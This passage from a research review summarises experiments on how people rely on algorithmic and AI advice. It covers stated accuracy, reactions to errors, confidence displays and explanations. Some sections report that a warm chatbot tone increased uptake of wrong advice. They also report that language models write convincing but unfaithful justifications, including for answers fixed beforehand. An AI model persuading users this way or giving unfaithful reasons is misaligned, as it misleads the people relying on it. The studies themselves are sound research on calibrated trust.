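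After 20 dates, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80 per cent. Before this feedback, people who had read a figure of 90 or 95 per cent followed the model more often than people who had read a lower figure or none. The figure accounted for 6.1 per cent of the variation in how often people switched to the model's answer. After the feedback, it still had an effect but accounted for only 1.4 per cent. Paying participants ten cents for each correct prediction made no detectable difference.

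All ten groups (five accuracy conditions, with and without the bonus) agreed with the model more often after the feedback. This included the groups that expected 95 per cent accuracy and saw 80, which should have relied on the model less if they had been comparing it with its advertised accuracy. Yin and colleagues think people compared the model's score with their own. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had done at least as well as the model, so nearly everyone had a reason to follow it more. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, and the researchers found one exception to it in their next experiment.

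In that experiment, 757 participants read that the model's accuracy was 60 or 90 per cent, then saw it score either 55 or 100 per cent. After a perfect score, people who had read the higher figure still followed the model more. After a score of 55, the stated figure made no detectable difference. Among people who had read 90 and seen 55, even those who had scored below 55 themselves did not clearly follow the model more. They may have given more weight to the model falling short of its stated accuracy than to it outscoring them.

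A third experiment, with 1,042 participants, combined stated accuracies of 50 or 90 per cent with observed accuracies of 55, 80 or 100 per cent. Everyone saw identical advice in the second half. Observed accuracy changed how much people relied on the advice, whichever figure they had read. The stated figure still affected reliance at every observed accuracy, including 55 per cent, probably because 50 and 90 are further apart than 60 and 90. Experience therefore weakens the effect of a claim but does not always remove it, which fits Lee and See's theory of calibrated trust fairly well.

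Giving more weight to experience is sensible when a model is used on cases unlike those its makers tested it on, but 20 cases are a small sample. A model that is right 80 per cent of the time will, by chance, get 13 or fewer of 20 cases right about 9 per cent of the time. Someone who sees such a run and disregards a true figure of 80 per cent will underrate the model.

These experiments measured how often people followed the model but did not separate the cases where it was right from those where it was wrong, so they don't show whether giving people an accuracy figure improved their decisions.

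Some people may also misread an accuracy figure by taking its mere presence as a sign of quality. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), participants tried to detect deception with a model's help. They trusted the model's predictions less when its stated accuracy was lower, but even a figure of 50 per cent, no better than tossing a coin, produced more trust than no figure. This effect almost disappeared when the researchers also explained the 50 per cent as a number of correct answers out of a total.

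Not every experiment found that result. In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), which also used deception detection, an accuracy statement and a set of guidelines did not significantly raise trust. Participants did trust the model's correct predictions more than its incorrect ones. They could not have distinguished these using an overall accuracy figure, so they must have relied on the text they were judging or on other help.

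### An "intelligent" system that answered at random

People may trust a system that has no accuracy. In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018) asked 12 people to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. As they typed, a gauge called the E-meter moved up and down, captioned as an algorithm's assessment of how positive or negative their writing was. The gauge actually moved at random whenever they typed a word of more than four letters, with a slow drift in one direction.

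Participants' median rating of the meter's accuracy was 5 on a seven-point scale, or "slightly accurate". Several tested it by typing cheerful words and became convinced that it worked. One noticed that the needle rose after "father" and "trust", and took this to mean that the meter understood them. Others made excuses for it, such as "I did not give it enough to work with". Three wrote as though it could detect a mood they had not expressed in words. These people trusted the meter too much, because its performance warranted no trust.

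The study can't show that the description caused the overtrust, because it had no comparison group that saw the same gauge without being told about an algorithm. A needle that moves in time with one's typing may be persuasive by itself, and a gauge that drifts at random towards "positive" or "negative" will match many people's mood by chance. The first four participants were contacts of the researchers, who changed the system after each of them, and the other eight were volunteers from Reddit. Nobody had to make a decision with the meter's help, so the study measured trust and not reliance. It does show that some people can test a random system and still believe in it, so experience doesn't always correct a false claim.

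### An adviser that seems to understand

A chatbot can also seem competent because of the way it talks. Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel (2026), in *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo*, tested this in April and May 2026 with 462 working adults who had recently used generative AI. Participants chose which of two countries had the larger population, read a message from an "AI" recommending the other country, and chose again. Half of them read a neutral message, and the rest read a warmer one that acknowledged their point of view and called their first choice understandable. Neither version gave evidence about the populations.

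| | Neutral message | Understanding message |
|---|---|---|
| Switched from a wrong answer to a right one | 26.3% | 39.4% |
| Switched from a right answer to a wrong one | 24.2% | 32.3% |

The understanding message made people follow both good and bad advice more often, and Mizrak and colleagues found no reliable difference between the two increases. Of the two fractions that Schemmer and colleagues use, relative AI reliance rose and relative self-reliance fell. Participants' first answers were right 64 per cent of the time. If both groups started out equally accurate, both finished at about 58 per cent, so the message did not improve overall accuracy.

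The overall result depends heavily on how good the adviser is. This one always recommended the option the participant had not chosen, so it was right only when the participant was wrong, which was 36 per cent of the time. If the same switching rates applied to an adviser that was right in 80 per cent of disagreements, people would end up with the right answer in 36 per cent of those disagreements after the neutral message and 45 per cent after the understanding message.

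The experiment can't show which of warmth, praise, personal wording and length mattered, because all four changed together. The messages were also scripted, so participants had no real conversation. People who thought the AI more socially intelligent also thought it more accurate, but they answered those questions after making their decisions, so the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. Mizrak and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with 410 participants, in which people who credited a language model with more intelligence took more of its advice. People who credited it with more feelings did not take more of its advice. This suggests that a friendly chatbot may gain influence mainly by seeming intelligent.

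### More precise information about quality

If people dislike algorithms only because they think them less able, good information about an answer should remove the dislike. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, a working paper from the University of Cyprus, turns this idea into a formula:

aversion = P / (P + S) × (believed human ability − believed algorithm ability) + extra dislike of algorithms

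P is the precision of people's prior beliefs about the quality of an answer, and S is the precision of what they can learn by looking at it. Suppose someone expects economists' answers to be 10 points better than chatbots' and has no other dislike of chatbots. If P and S are equal, she marks a chatbot's answer down by 5 points. If S is four times P, she marks it down by only 2. Better information reduces aversion that comes from beliefs but not aversion that comes from taste.

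Antoniou tested the prediction in March 2025 with 349 people in Britain. Each judged whether five answers to economics questions were correct. Some read that the answers came from economists, some read that they came from AI chatbots, and the rest read nothing about the source. The answers were the same under each label. One set of questions had clear mathematical answers, which represented precise information, and the other called for judgement about policy. Each participant's score was the number of answers they accepted minus the number they rejected.

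Participants did not favour the economists on either set. The economists' answers scored 0.26 higher on the policy questions, on a scale from −5 to 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On the mathematical questions, they scored 0.12 lower. Because the experiment found no aversion, it could not show whether precise information reduces it. The experiment also cannot rule out a modest aversion. Antoniou calculates that it had only about a 52 per cent chance of detecting a small to moderate effect on the policy questions.

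The comparison with unlabelled answers is more direct evidence of what a statement of competence can do. Three of the five answers were correct, so a perfect judge would have scored 1. On the mathematical questions, participants who knew nothing about the source averaged −1.63, those who read "economists" averaged −0.59, and those who read "AI chatbots" averaged −0.47. Both labels therefore moved the average closer to 1. But a participant who accepted both wrong answers and only one right one would also have scored 1, despite judging only one of the five answers correctly. On the policy questions, naming the source made no significant difference.

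### Confidence in individual answers

Unlike an overall accuracy figure, a confidence score varies from one answer to the next, so it can show people which answers to check if low scores go with wrong answers. Language models can also express confidence in words, for example by saying "I'm not sure." *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites four earlier studies for the finding that conveying uncertainty can reduce reliance on language models. Its own experiment varied general messages about what language models are like and found no simple effect of those messages on reliance.

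Lower reliance is an improvement only if the chatbot expresses doubt about the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a chatbot gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and expresses doubt about 30. A user checks only those 30. If they include 15 of the 20 errors, she can catch 15. If the chatbot expresses doubt at random, they will include about six errors, so she can catch only about six with the same amount of checking. She accepts 70 per cent of the answers unchecked in both cases, so an experiment that measured only that percentage would not detect the difference.

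*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured people's responses to right and wrong advice separately. Participants solved visual reasoning puzzles, either alone or with an AI's prediction. Some of those given a prediction also saw the probabilities the AI gave to the possible answers, and others saw an explanation written by a language model. People shown the probabilities recovered from 37.5 per cent of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 16.2 per cent for people shown the explanations. But they also agreed with fewer of its correct predictions, 75.8 per cent compared with 84.2 per cent.

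This is some evidence that showing the AI's confidence in each answer helps people find its errors, though the recovery rates are descriptive and the gain was not clear in overall accuracy. People working alone solved 24.6 per cent of the puzzles, and those with AI help solved between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, with no significant differences among the forms of help. If recovering from a wrong prediction means reaching the right answer, the rates imply that people do better with probabilities than with explanations only when the AI is wrong more than about 28 per cent of the time. With a more accurate AI, people shown probabilities would lose more by doubting its correct answers than they would gain by catching its mistakes.

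## Experiments on how people respond to an algorithm's errors

Anyone who uses a forecasting algorithm long enough will see it make mistakes. In the speed-dating experiments by Yin and colleagues, mistakes did not put people off, and participants followed a model more after learning it had been right on 16 of 20 dates. The best-known experiments on the subject found that mistakes did put people off, which cost the participants money.

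### Choosing a forecaster after seeing its mistakes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) report five studies in *Algorithm Aversion*. In the first study, 361 people played admissions officers at a business school. They used details such as test scores and work experience to forecast how well real students had done, as a percentile among their classmates. The researchers told them about a statistical model that used the same details to forecast the same outcome.

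The researchers then split participants at random into four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the true results, one made 15 forecasts and saw how they turned out, one did both, and one did neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's forecasts or their own for the next ten students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth. *An example data analysis*, which reworks the original data, gives the number who made each choice.

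| Forecasts seen before choosing | People | Chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 59 (65%) |
| Their own | 90 | 57 (63%) |
| The model's | 90 | 23 (26%) |
| Both | 90 | 21 (23%) |

Seeing the model's mistakes reduced the share of participants who chose it from nearly two thirds to about a quarter, while seeing their own mistakes made almost no difference. On average, participants would have earned $1.78 using the model and $1.38 using their own forecasts. Even participants who had seen the model outperform them over the 15 forecasts chose it less often than those who had never seen it forecast.

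Seeing the model's forecasts lowered people's trust in it and brought their estimates of its accuracy closer to the truth. People who had seen no forecasts estimated that 47 per cent of the model's would land within five percentiles of the truth, while people who had seen only the model's forecasts estimated 28 per cent. The average earnings imply that the true figure was about 18 per cent. The second group still overestimated their own accuracy, expecting 33 per cent of their own forecasts to land that close when the true figure was about 14 per cent.

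People's beliefs about accuracy don't fully explain their choices. Those who had seen both sets of forecasts rated the model as slightly more accurate than themselves (37 per cent against 32), yet 77 per cent of them bet on themselves. They gave these estimates after choosing, though, and may have believed something different beforehand. The model's lead was also hard to see, because at hit rates of 18 and 14 per cent, 15 forecasts give the model about 2.7 hits and the participant about 2.1.

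The other studies varied the pay, the task and the rival forecaster:

- In Study 2, all 206 participants saw both sets of forecasts, under three pay rules. Those who earned money for coming within 20 percentiles chose the model least often, because the easier target made them more confident in their own forecasts.
- In Studies 3a and 3b, with 410 and 1,036 online workers, the task was to rank US states by airline passengers. The model's average error was about four ranks and the participants' about eight, but seeing the model at work still made people less likely to choose it.
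- In Study 4, 354 people chose between the model and another participant. Seeing the model's forecasts again reduced its support, so pride in one's own work can't be the whole explanation.

The effect was sometimes smaller than in Study 1. In Study 3b, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to be perfect, 63 per cent of those who had not seen its forecasts chose it, compared with 55 per cent of those who had. In Study 3a, the difference was not statistically clear when the comparison included only people who had seen the model perform better. Dietvorst and colleagues ran Study 3b as a larger repeat of 3a because some similar studies before 3a had given weaker results.

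Study 3b also bears on theories of why people abandon algorithms. People with no experience of the task expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves, but the model got six and they got two. This fits Dzindolet's idea that people start with unrealistic expectations of machines, although they also expected too much of themselves. The results fit Einhorn's idea less well, since every group thought the model was more likely than a person to make a perfect forecast. That belief is also hard to reconcile with Dietvorst's later theory, under which people who want an exact answer should have picked the model.

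Participants rated people as better than the model at learning from mistakes. Other researchers have since tested whether showing people that a system improves after errors keeps them using it.

### When people can combine the two judgements

Participants had to use either the model or the human forecaster for all of their paid forecasts. At work, people can often combine the two, and that may be their best option. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is always off by 12 percentiles and a person by 16, and that they err in opposite directions half the time. The midpoint of their forecasts is off by 2 percentiles in those cases and by 14 in the rest. Its average error is 8, which is lower than the model's or the person's.

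Participants in these studies had to choose between the model's forecasts and their own, so someone who would have moved halfway towards the model but bet on herself counted as averse to the algorithm. After seeing both sets of forecasts, 23 per cent chose the model, but the studies did not measure how much weight the other 77 per cent would have given its advice. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey later reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

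This difference may help explain why Yin and colleagues got the opposite result. Their participants could accept or reject each prediction separately. Their model also had a much better record, which participants saw as a single score instead of watching one error after another. Any of these differences could have made the model's mistakes easier to forgive.

### First impressions and recovery

A single choice after 15 forecasts is weak evidence of how people use an algorithm over several weeks. Chacon, Kausel and Reyes (2022), in *A longitudinal approach for understanding algorithm use*, had 401 people make financial predictions over 18 days, with advice from either a human or an algorithm. When the advice was inaccurate, people used the algorithm's advice less than the human's, even though both performed equally badly.

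The penalty for the inaccurate algorithm followed a logarithmic curve, so most of the change came early. Such a curve changes as much between day 1 and day 2 as between day 8 and day 16. Chacon and colleagues conclude that first impressions are crucial. A more direct test would show two groups the same errors in a different order, so that only one group saw the worst errors first.

Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice*, studied reliance one decision at a time. At the University of Mainz, 88 people played 50 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against human opponents, advised by a learning algorithm that looked for patterns in the opponent's play. In each round, the player made a provisional choice, saw the algorithm's recommendation, decided whether to switch and immediately learned the result. Players earned money for wins and draws in randomly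 selected rounds.

When the advice contradicted their provisional choice, players rejected it 50.2 per cent of the time. The table shows this rate after each kind of result in the previous round.

| Result of the previous round | After following the advice | After rejecting the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Win | 15.5% | 79.0% |
| Draw | 27.5% | 79.4% |
| Loss | 37.1% | 58.0% |

Part of the gap between the columns exists because some players rejected far more advice than others throughout. But in both columns, players were also about 21 percentage points less likely to repeat what they had just done after a loss than after a win. After rejecting the advice, they were as satisfied with a draw as with a win, but after following it, they saw a draw as a partial failure. Gill and colleagues interpret this as self-serving, with players judging the algorithm more strictly than themselves.

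Gill and colleagues found that the more often the algorithm's advice would have won in the first five rounds, the less often players rejected it later (correlation −0.29). Errors in those rounds were only weakly correlated with later rejection (0.14), but the correlation rose to 0.31 when the researchers counted errors in the first 20 rounds. Early success can therefore make people less likely to reject an algorithm's advice, an effect that Dietvorst and colleagues' design was less suited to detect.

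Results in this game were a poor guide to the algorithm's quality. Always following it raised the chance of winning a round from 30.8 to 35.2 per cent, or about two extra wins in 50 rounds, but luck alone typically changes the number of wins by about three. Players who changed strategy after a single loss were reacting mostly to chance, and they did not get closer to the better strategy with experience. Players who rejected less advice than the median player beat their opponents on average, while those who rejected more did worse than theirs, and the gap between the two groups grew as the game went on.

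Trust can also recover. In July 2025, Han and Ko gave 294 South Korean adults with experience of investment funds three rounds of imaginary financial advice from either a human expert or an AI "robo-advisor" (*Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*). In the second round, about two thirds of participants learned that the recommended fund had lost money, and half of these then read an explanation of what had gone wrong. Trust among those who learned of a loss fell by about 0.95 points on a seven-point scale, compared with people whose advice stayed accurate.

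| Experience in the second round | Trust in round 1 | Trust in round 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate advice | 4.60 | 4.88 |
| Error, then explanation | 4.50 | 4.75 |
| Error, no explanation | 4.55 | 4.73 |

By the third round, trust was above its starting level in all three groups, though the rise in the group without an explanation could have been due to chance. Han and Ko report that the explanation significantly helped trust to recover, but people who read it ended with trust only 0.02 points higher than those who did not. The rise in the group that saw no error suggests that something besides repair also increased trust, such as growing familiarity with the task.

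Han and Ko found no detectable difference in how much people lost trust in the human adviser and in the AI, so their data don't support their description of trust in AI as unusually sensitive to errors. Chacon and colleagues got a different result over 18 days, but they measured how much people used the advice, whereas Han and Ko's participants answered questionnaires about imaginary investments. A loss on one fund is also weak evidence of bad advice, since a sensible investment can lose money.

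### Violated expectations

One explanation for these reactions is surprise. People expect a system to give a sensible answer and trust it less when the answer doesn't match what they can see for themselves. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, tested this at Saarland University with data from August and September 2022. Their 218 participants read the CVs of six applicants for a job as an insurance and finance clerk, saw an algorithm's suitability score for each, and gave their own score from 0 to 100.

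The researchers wrote the scores themselves. For three applicants, the score matched the average judgement of six graduate students in organisational psychology, which served as the correct answer. For the other three, it was 40 per cent too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as final grade and English skills, had affected each score. When the score was too low, so were the bars, and a good grade might therefore appear as a weakness. A participant who compared the chart with the CV could have spotted the mistake.

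| Average response | Accurate scores | Inaccurate scores |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise at the score (1 to 5) | 2.74 | 3.36 |
| Trust in the algorithm (1 to 5) | 2.97 | 2.53 |
| Distance between own score and algorithm's (points) | 14.7 | 26.9 |

People rightly moved further from the inaccurate scores. To estimate the role of surprise, Hunsicker and colleagues used mediation analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through a suspected cause from the part that does not. Surprise accounted for essentially all of the fall in trust, but only 5.3 of the 12.3 points by which people moved further from the scores. They suggest that the rest may reflect anchoring, a tendency to stay close to any number one has just seen.

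This supports the idea that violated expectations matter, but it does not prove that surprise caused the fall in trust. The researchers controlled the accuracy of the scores, not how surprised people felt. Participants reported their surprise and trust together, after giving their own score, so both answers could reflect a single impression that the algorithm was wrong. Hunsicker and colleagues had also preregistered perceived competence as the mechanism, and switched to surprise while writing the paper.

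The bar charts made people feel that they understood the algorithm better, but did not make them more surprised by wrong scores. The charts also kept people closer to the algorithm's scores when these were wrong, with no clear effect when they were right. An explanation is supposed to help people rely less on wrong scores, and the charts did the opposite, though this finding came from an exploratory analysis.

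People can also reject an algorithm's errors without thinking much less of it. In the Saarland experiment, the average rating of the algorithm's accuracy fell only from 2.72 to 2.51 out of 5 after a run of badly wrong scores. *Influence of the algorithm's reliability and transparency in the user's decision-making process* (Zanwar, 2023), a smaller experiment, found no clear change. Its 61 participants, 45 of them medical students or professionals, estimated the probability that each of 15 skin lesions was a melanoma. One version of the algorithm was right every time, and the other made three noticeable errors. Some participants also learned how the algorithm's developers had trained it and how often it erred.

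Neither reliability nor this information clearly affected people's confidence in the algorithm or how much they said it had influenced them. But with about 30 people on each side of a comparison, the experiment could reliably detect only large differences, of around 0.7 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a moderate effect.

People's behaviour differed from what they said. On average, their estimates were 20.1 points from the less reliable algorithm's and 14.2 points from the fully reliable one's. People could have produced this gap without losing faith in the less reliable algorithm. The average would be the same if they stayed as close to its 12 correct predictions as the other group did to the fully reliable algorithm's, and moved about 44 points away from each of the three wrong ones. That would be close to ideal behaviour, and a questionnaire about trust would not detect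 it.

### The emergency robot

Some people keep following a machine even after it makes an obvious mistake. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette et al., 2016), a robot led 26 people to a meeting room, guiding half of them badly. The researchers then staged an emergency with smoke and an alarm, and the robot directed people to an exit other than the door they had entered by. All 26 followed it. In small follow-up tests, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave the way they had come in.

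Everyone in the main test followed the robot, so its earlier mistake may have lowered their trust without changing what they did. The sample was only 13 people, but if the true share of followers were 80 per cent, all 13 would follow the robot only about 5 per cent of the time. So the recent error did not make people abandon the robot in the large numbers that Dietvorst and colleagues saw.

Several differences between the two situations could explain this. The forecasters could take their time and had a rival forecast to bet on, while the people in the smoke had to act at once. They may have assumed that a robot in an emergency had information they lacked, or suspected that the alarm was staged and played along. In the main test, they also had no evidence that the robot's exit was a bad one, so following it was not clearly a mistake, and the dark-room test is better evidence of overreliance.

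### How reliable an aid must be

People who follow an unreliable machine can do worse than they would with no machine. Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, estimated how reliable a diagnostic aid, such as an alarm that signals a fault, must be to help. They combined 35 results from 20 studies and fitted a line relating each aid's reliability to how much it helped. The estimated benefit fell to zero at a reliability of about 0.70. Below that, people on average did worse with the aid than without it.

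The existence of a threshold below which aids do harm suggests that people relied on bad aids too much or lost time and attention to them, since an aid they could ignore without effort would never do harm. The threshold must vary, because an aid whose errors a person can't recognise helps her only if it is right more often than she is. An aid that is right 65 per cent of the time helps someone who is right 60 per cent of the time, but one that is right 85 per cent of the time harms someone who is right 90 per cent. A person who can recognise the aid's errors may gain from a much less accurate one, as in Fok and Weld's example of an image classifier that is right one time in ten.

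The figure of 0.70 is therefore an average over the tasks and people in those 20 studies. It also gives equal weight to missed faults and false alarms, though one is usually worse than the other in a hospital or a cockpit. All of the studies date from 2007 or earlier and concern aids that diagnose a condition, so the threshold is not a reliable standard for a chatbot that writes reports or computer code.

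### Rate, timing, size and obviousness

Reliability measures only the rate of errors. People can react very differently to two algorithms that are each wrong one time in ten, depending on when the errors come, how large they are and whether people can recognise them. An early error does more damage if people form their opinion in the first few days, as Chacon and colleagues found. A late error comes after the user has seen many good answers, so she has reason to treat it as an exception.

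The Saarland researchers chose large errors because they are easier to notice, after a pilot study with scores that were 20, 30 or 40 per cent too low. But people's reactions don't depend only on the size of an error. Dietvorst's model made smaller errors on average than the participants did, yet they still lost more confidence in it than in themselves.

How obvious an error is depends on what the user already knows. If a translation app gets "good morning" wrong, the mistake is trivial and everyone can see it, but a wrong term in a contract may be serious and invisible to anyone who needs the app. Han and Ko cite earlier research in which errors on simpler tasks damaged trust more. People can easily override an obvious error, but seeing it may put them off the system's good answers. They end up following the errors they don't notice, which do no harm to their trust.

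Rare errors can be hard to catch even when they are just as noticeable as common ones. In a hypothetical example, a user reads 1,000 yes-or-no answers from an algorithm. She suspects 90 per cent of the wrong answers and 10 per cent of the right ones.

| | Algorithm wrong 20% of the time | Algorithm wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 200 | 10 |
| Wrong answers she suspects | 180 | 9 |
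| Right answers she suspects | 80 | 99 |
| Share of her suspicions that are justified | 69% | 8% |

She is equally good at spotting errors from either algorithm. With the less reliable one, she should reverse every answer she suspects, because she corrects 180 errors and spoils 80 correct answers. With the more reliable one, she would correct nine errors and spoil 99 correct answers, so she does better to ignore her suspicions and let all ten errors through. To catch these rare errors, she would need a second, more accurate check, which she would have to make 12 times for every error she found.

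People who use a more accurate algorithm also get less practice at spotting its errors. Someone who sees 50 answers from an algorithm that is wrong 1 per cent of the time has a 61 per cent chance of encountering no errors, so she may never learn what they look like. She may also stop looking for them. One experiment examined this possibility by giving recruiters better or worse algorithms.

The more reliable algorithm is still the better choice. It leaves the user with ten wrong answers out of 1,000 if she accepts everything, while the less reliable one leaves her with 100 even after she reverses every answer she suspects.

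## Experiments on explanations

In the Saarland experiment on job applicants, bar charts explaining each score kept people closer to the scores that were wrong, even though explanations should help users spot an algorithm's rare mistakes by revealing the bad reasons behind them. Results elsewhere vary a good deal, partly because researchers use "explanation" for things that help readers in very different ways.

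### Kinds of explanation

Suppose an algorithm advises a bank to refuse a loan. The loan officer might see any of the following.

| Kind of explanation | What the officer sees |
|---|---|
| Feature highlights | A chart in which two missed payments count most against the applicant |
| Examples | Three past applicants with similar records, all of whom defaulted |
| Counterfactual | A note that an extra $4,000 of income would have changed the advice |
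| Written reasons | A paragraph arguing that the applicant is a poor risk |
| Sources | Links to the applicant's credit report and payslips |

One common way to produce highlights is to change the input and measure how the output changes. Ruth Cohen and colleagues, in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, did this for pictures by sliding a small black square across them and recording how much the model's score for its answer changed at each position. A heatmap then showed participants where covering the picture had made the most difference. A counterfactual instead gives a small change to the input that would have led to a different output.

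A language model can write reasons for an answer without anyone measuring what influenced it, and whether or not those reasons played a part in producing it. Some models also write out a chain of thought, a series of steps that comes before the answer. Unlike these other kinds of explanation, sources point to material outside the algorithm that people can read for themselves.

### Convincing reasons and real reasons

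Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes three qualities of an explanation. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the output, and useful if it helps people achieve a goal, such as making a better decision. A plausible explanation may be neither faithful nor useful.

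For an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) needed a right and a wrong answer to each question, both with explanations. They asked ChatGPT why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct, and it wrote a paragraph of supporting detail each time. Because the researchers had chosen the answers beforehand, neither paragraph could describe how a model had arrived at its answer. Yet the paragraphs were similar to those ChatGPT wrote when asked only the question.

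Before the experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people think aloud as they answered questions with ChatGPT. Nine of them thought its replies included a fairly faithful account of how it had reached its answers, often because a reply cited sources or set out its steps. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, firmly rejected the idea. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) cites research by Turpin which found that even the steps a model writes out in a chain of thought may misrepresent the reasons for its answer.

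Highlights are more closely tied to the computation because they come from measuring how the output responds to the input, but they still give only a simplified picture of the computation.

An explanation's faithfulness matters little when people use it to check a single answer, as Fok and Weld argued, but it matters more when they use explanations to predict how the algorithm will treat other cases. Suppose a loan model's written reasons always mention missed payments, but its output depends mostly on the applicant's postcode. A loan officer who has read a hundred of these explanations will look for mistakes about payments and miss the applicants whom the model refused because of where they live.

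### More agreement with right and wrong advice

Two papers from 2021 cast doubt on the long-held belief that explanations improve how people rely on AI. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people accept more of an AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that seeing how a model reached its prediction could make people less likely to notice its large errors. Nidhi Mishra and colleagues, who summarise both papers in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, say that people in the second study were examining the model's reasoning instead of the case itself. Explanations of this kind can therefore take attention away from checking the prediction.

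Mishra and colleagues found much the same with a recent model. Their 240 participants were adults in Germany and Austria with some experience of buying or judging used cars. Each saw 16 real car adverts collected in June 2026 and decided whether the price was reasonable or too high. Three car experts had decided the correct answers. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1 had judged each car three times, from the photographs, from the specifications, and from both together. Everyone saw the overall verdict, which was right for 75 per cent of the cars. Half the participants also saw written explanations, and half saw the separate verdicts from the photographs and the specifications, with 60 people in each of the four combinations.

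| Comparison | Followed right advice | Overrode wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 69.9% | 40.0% |
| With explanations | 74.6% | 37.7% |
| Overall verdict only | 69.8% | 41.9% |
| Separate verdicts as well | 74.7% | 35.8% |

Explanations clearly made people follow right advice more often. They did not help people override wrong advice, which happened slightly less often, though that drop could easily be due to chance. Total accuracy rose by about three percentage points, to 65.4 per cent. Participants would have scored 75 per cent by accepting every verdict, so they benefited from following the AI more.

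The experiment does not establish whether explanations increased agreement more for right advice than for wrong advice. Agreement rose by 4.7 points for right advice and 2.3 points for wrong advice, but a direct test found no reliable difference between these increases. Only a quarter of the verdicts were wrong, so the estimate for wrong advice is much less precise.

Seeing the separate verdicts agree gave people a false sign that the AI was accurate. When the verdicts from the photographs and the specifications agreed, showing them raised the share of right advice that people followed from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent, but cut the share of wrong advice that they overrode from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. Agreement did not make the AI more likely to be right, because the researchers had chosen the adverts so that it was right 75 per cent of the time whether or not the verdicts agreed. The verdicts also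 came from the same model, so they were not fully independent. When they disagreed, showing the disagreement changed nothing. The AI misjudged only eight cars with agreeing verdicts and eight with conflicting ones, so a few unusual adverts could have affected the sizes of the effects.

According to Mishra and colleagues, neither kind of display helped people find errors, because both described how the system had reached its advice without adding any evidence about the car. That fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification.

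### Visual puzzles and logic questions

One of Cohen and colleagues' experiments shows that written reasons can also help people find mistakes. They tested several kinds of help with visual puzzles and with logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools. The participants were university students in science and technology, who earned ten shekels for each correct answer. In both experiments, each person answered ten fairly hard questions, chosen so that the AI was right on six and wrong on four.

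In the puzzles, participants had to pick the missing panel of a pattern from eight options. Seeing the AI's probabilities led to more recoveries from its errors than reading a written explanation, but to less agreement with its right answers. To count as a recovery, a participant had to reject the AI's answer and also choose the correct one. The two rates therefore give final accuracy directly. For people shown probabilities, it was

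0.6 × 0.758 + 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.605

or 60.5 per cent. The same sum for written explanations, with 84.2 per cent agreement and 16.2 per cent recovery, gives 57.0 per cent.

The apparently large difference in recovery comes from groups of only 20 people. With four wrong answers per person, each group had 80 chances to recover. People shown probabilities recovered 30 times, and people shown explanations recovered 13 times. Across the four groups with AI help, the differences in recovery rates fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055), and the differences in agreement rates were not close to significant (p = 0.21). Accuracy did not differ reliably either.

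The two groups also used different AI systems and different puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general language model from Anthropic, supplied the written explanations and their accompanying answers. DCNet, a small network trained on puzzles of this type, supplied the probabilities. Even a significant result could have come from the puzzles rather than the form of help.

The probabilities contained information that people failed to use. Cohen and colleagues calculated how often participants would have been right if they had accepted the AI's answer whenever its top probability was more than ten percentage points above the next, and otherwise kept their own. This rule would have been right 69.5 per cent of the time, against 60.5 per cent for the participants. Most of the gain came from accepting more of the AI's right answers, since agreement with them rose to 95.0 per cent while recovery fell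 to 31.2 per cent. The researchers fixed the threshold before they looked at participants' performance, but nobody has tested the rule on a new group.

For the logic questions, 80 students worked with answers from GPT-5, again with 20 per group. The model's written explanations had the best results on every measure.

| Help with the logic questions | Agreed with right answers | Recovered from wrong answers | Final accuracy |
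|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With the AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| With an expert's written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the group with the AI's explanations beat the AI's own accuracy of 60 per cent, and it was significantly more accurate than each of the other groups. The evidence on recovery is weaker than it appears, because Cohen and colleagues report exactly the same test result for recovery as for accuracy. That is unlikely for two different measures, so one of the results is probably a copying error. The experiment also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether people with explanations did better than people alone.

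The explanations may have worked here because the researchers had asked GPT-5 for a sentence or two about every option, including the ones it had not chosen. A reader could compare the case for the AI's answer with the case for each alternative, and might see that an alternative had the stronger case. Cohen and colleagues suggest another reason, that logic questions and written explanations are both in words, whereas a reader has to translate a paragraph about a visual puzzle back into shapes. But being in words can't be enough, because the experts' explanations were also in words and helped much less.

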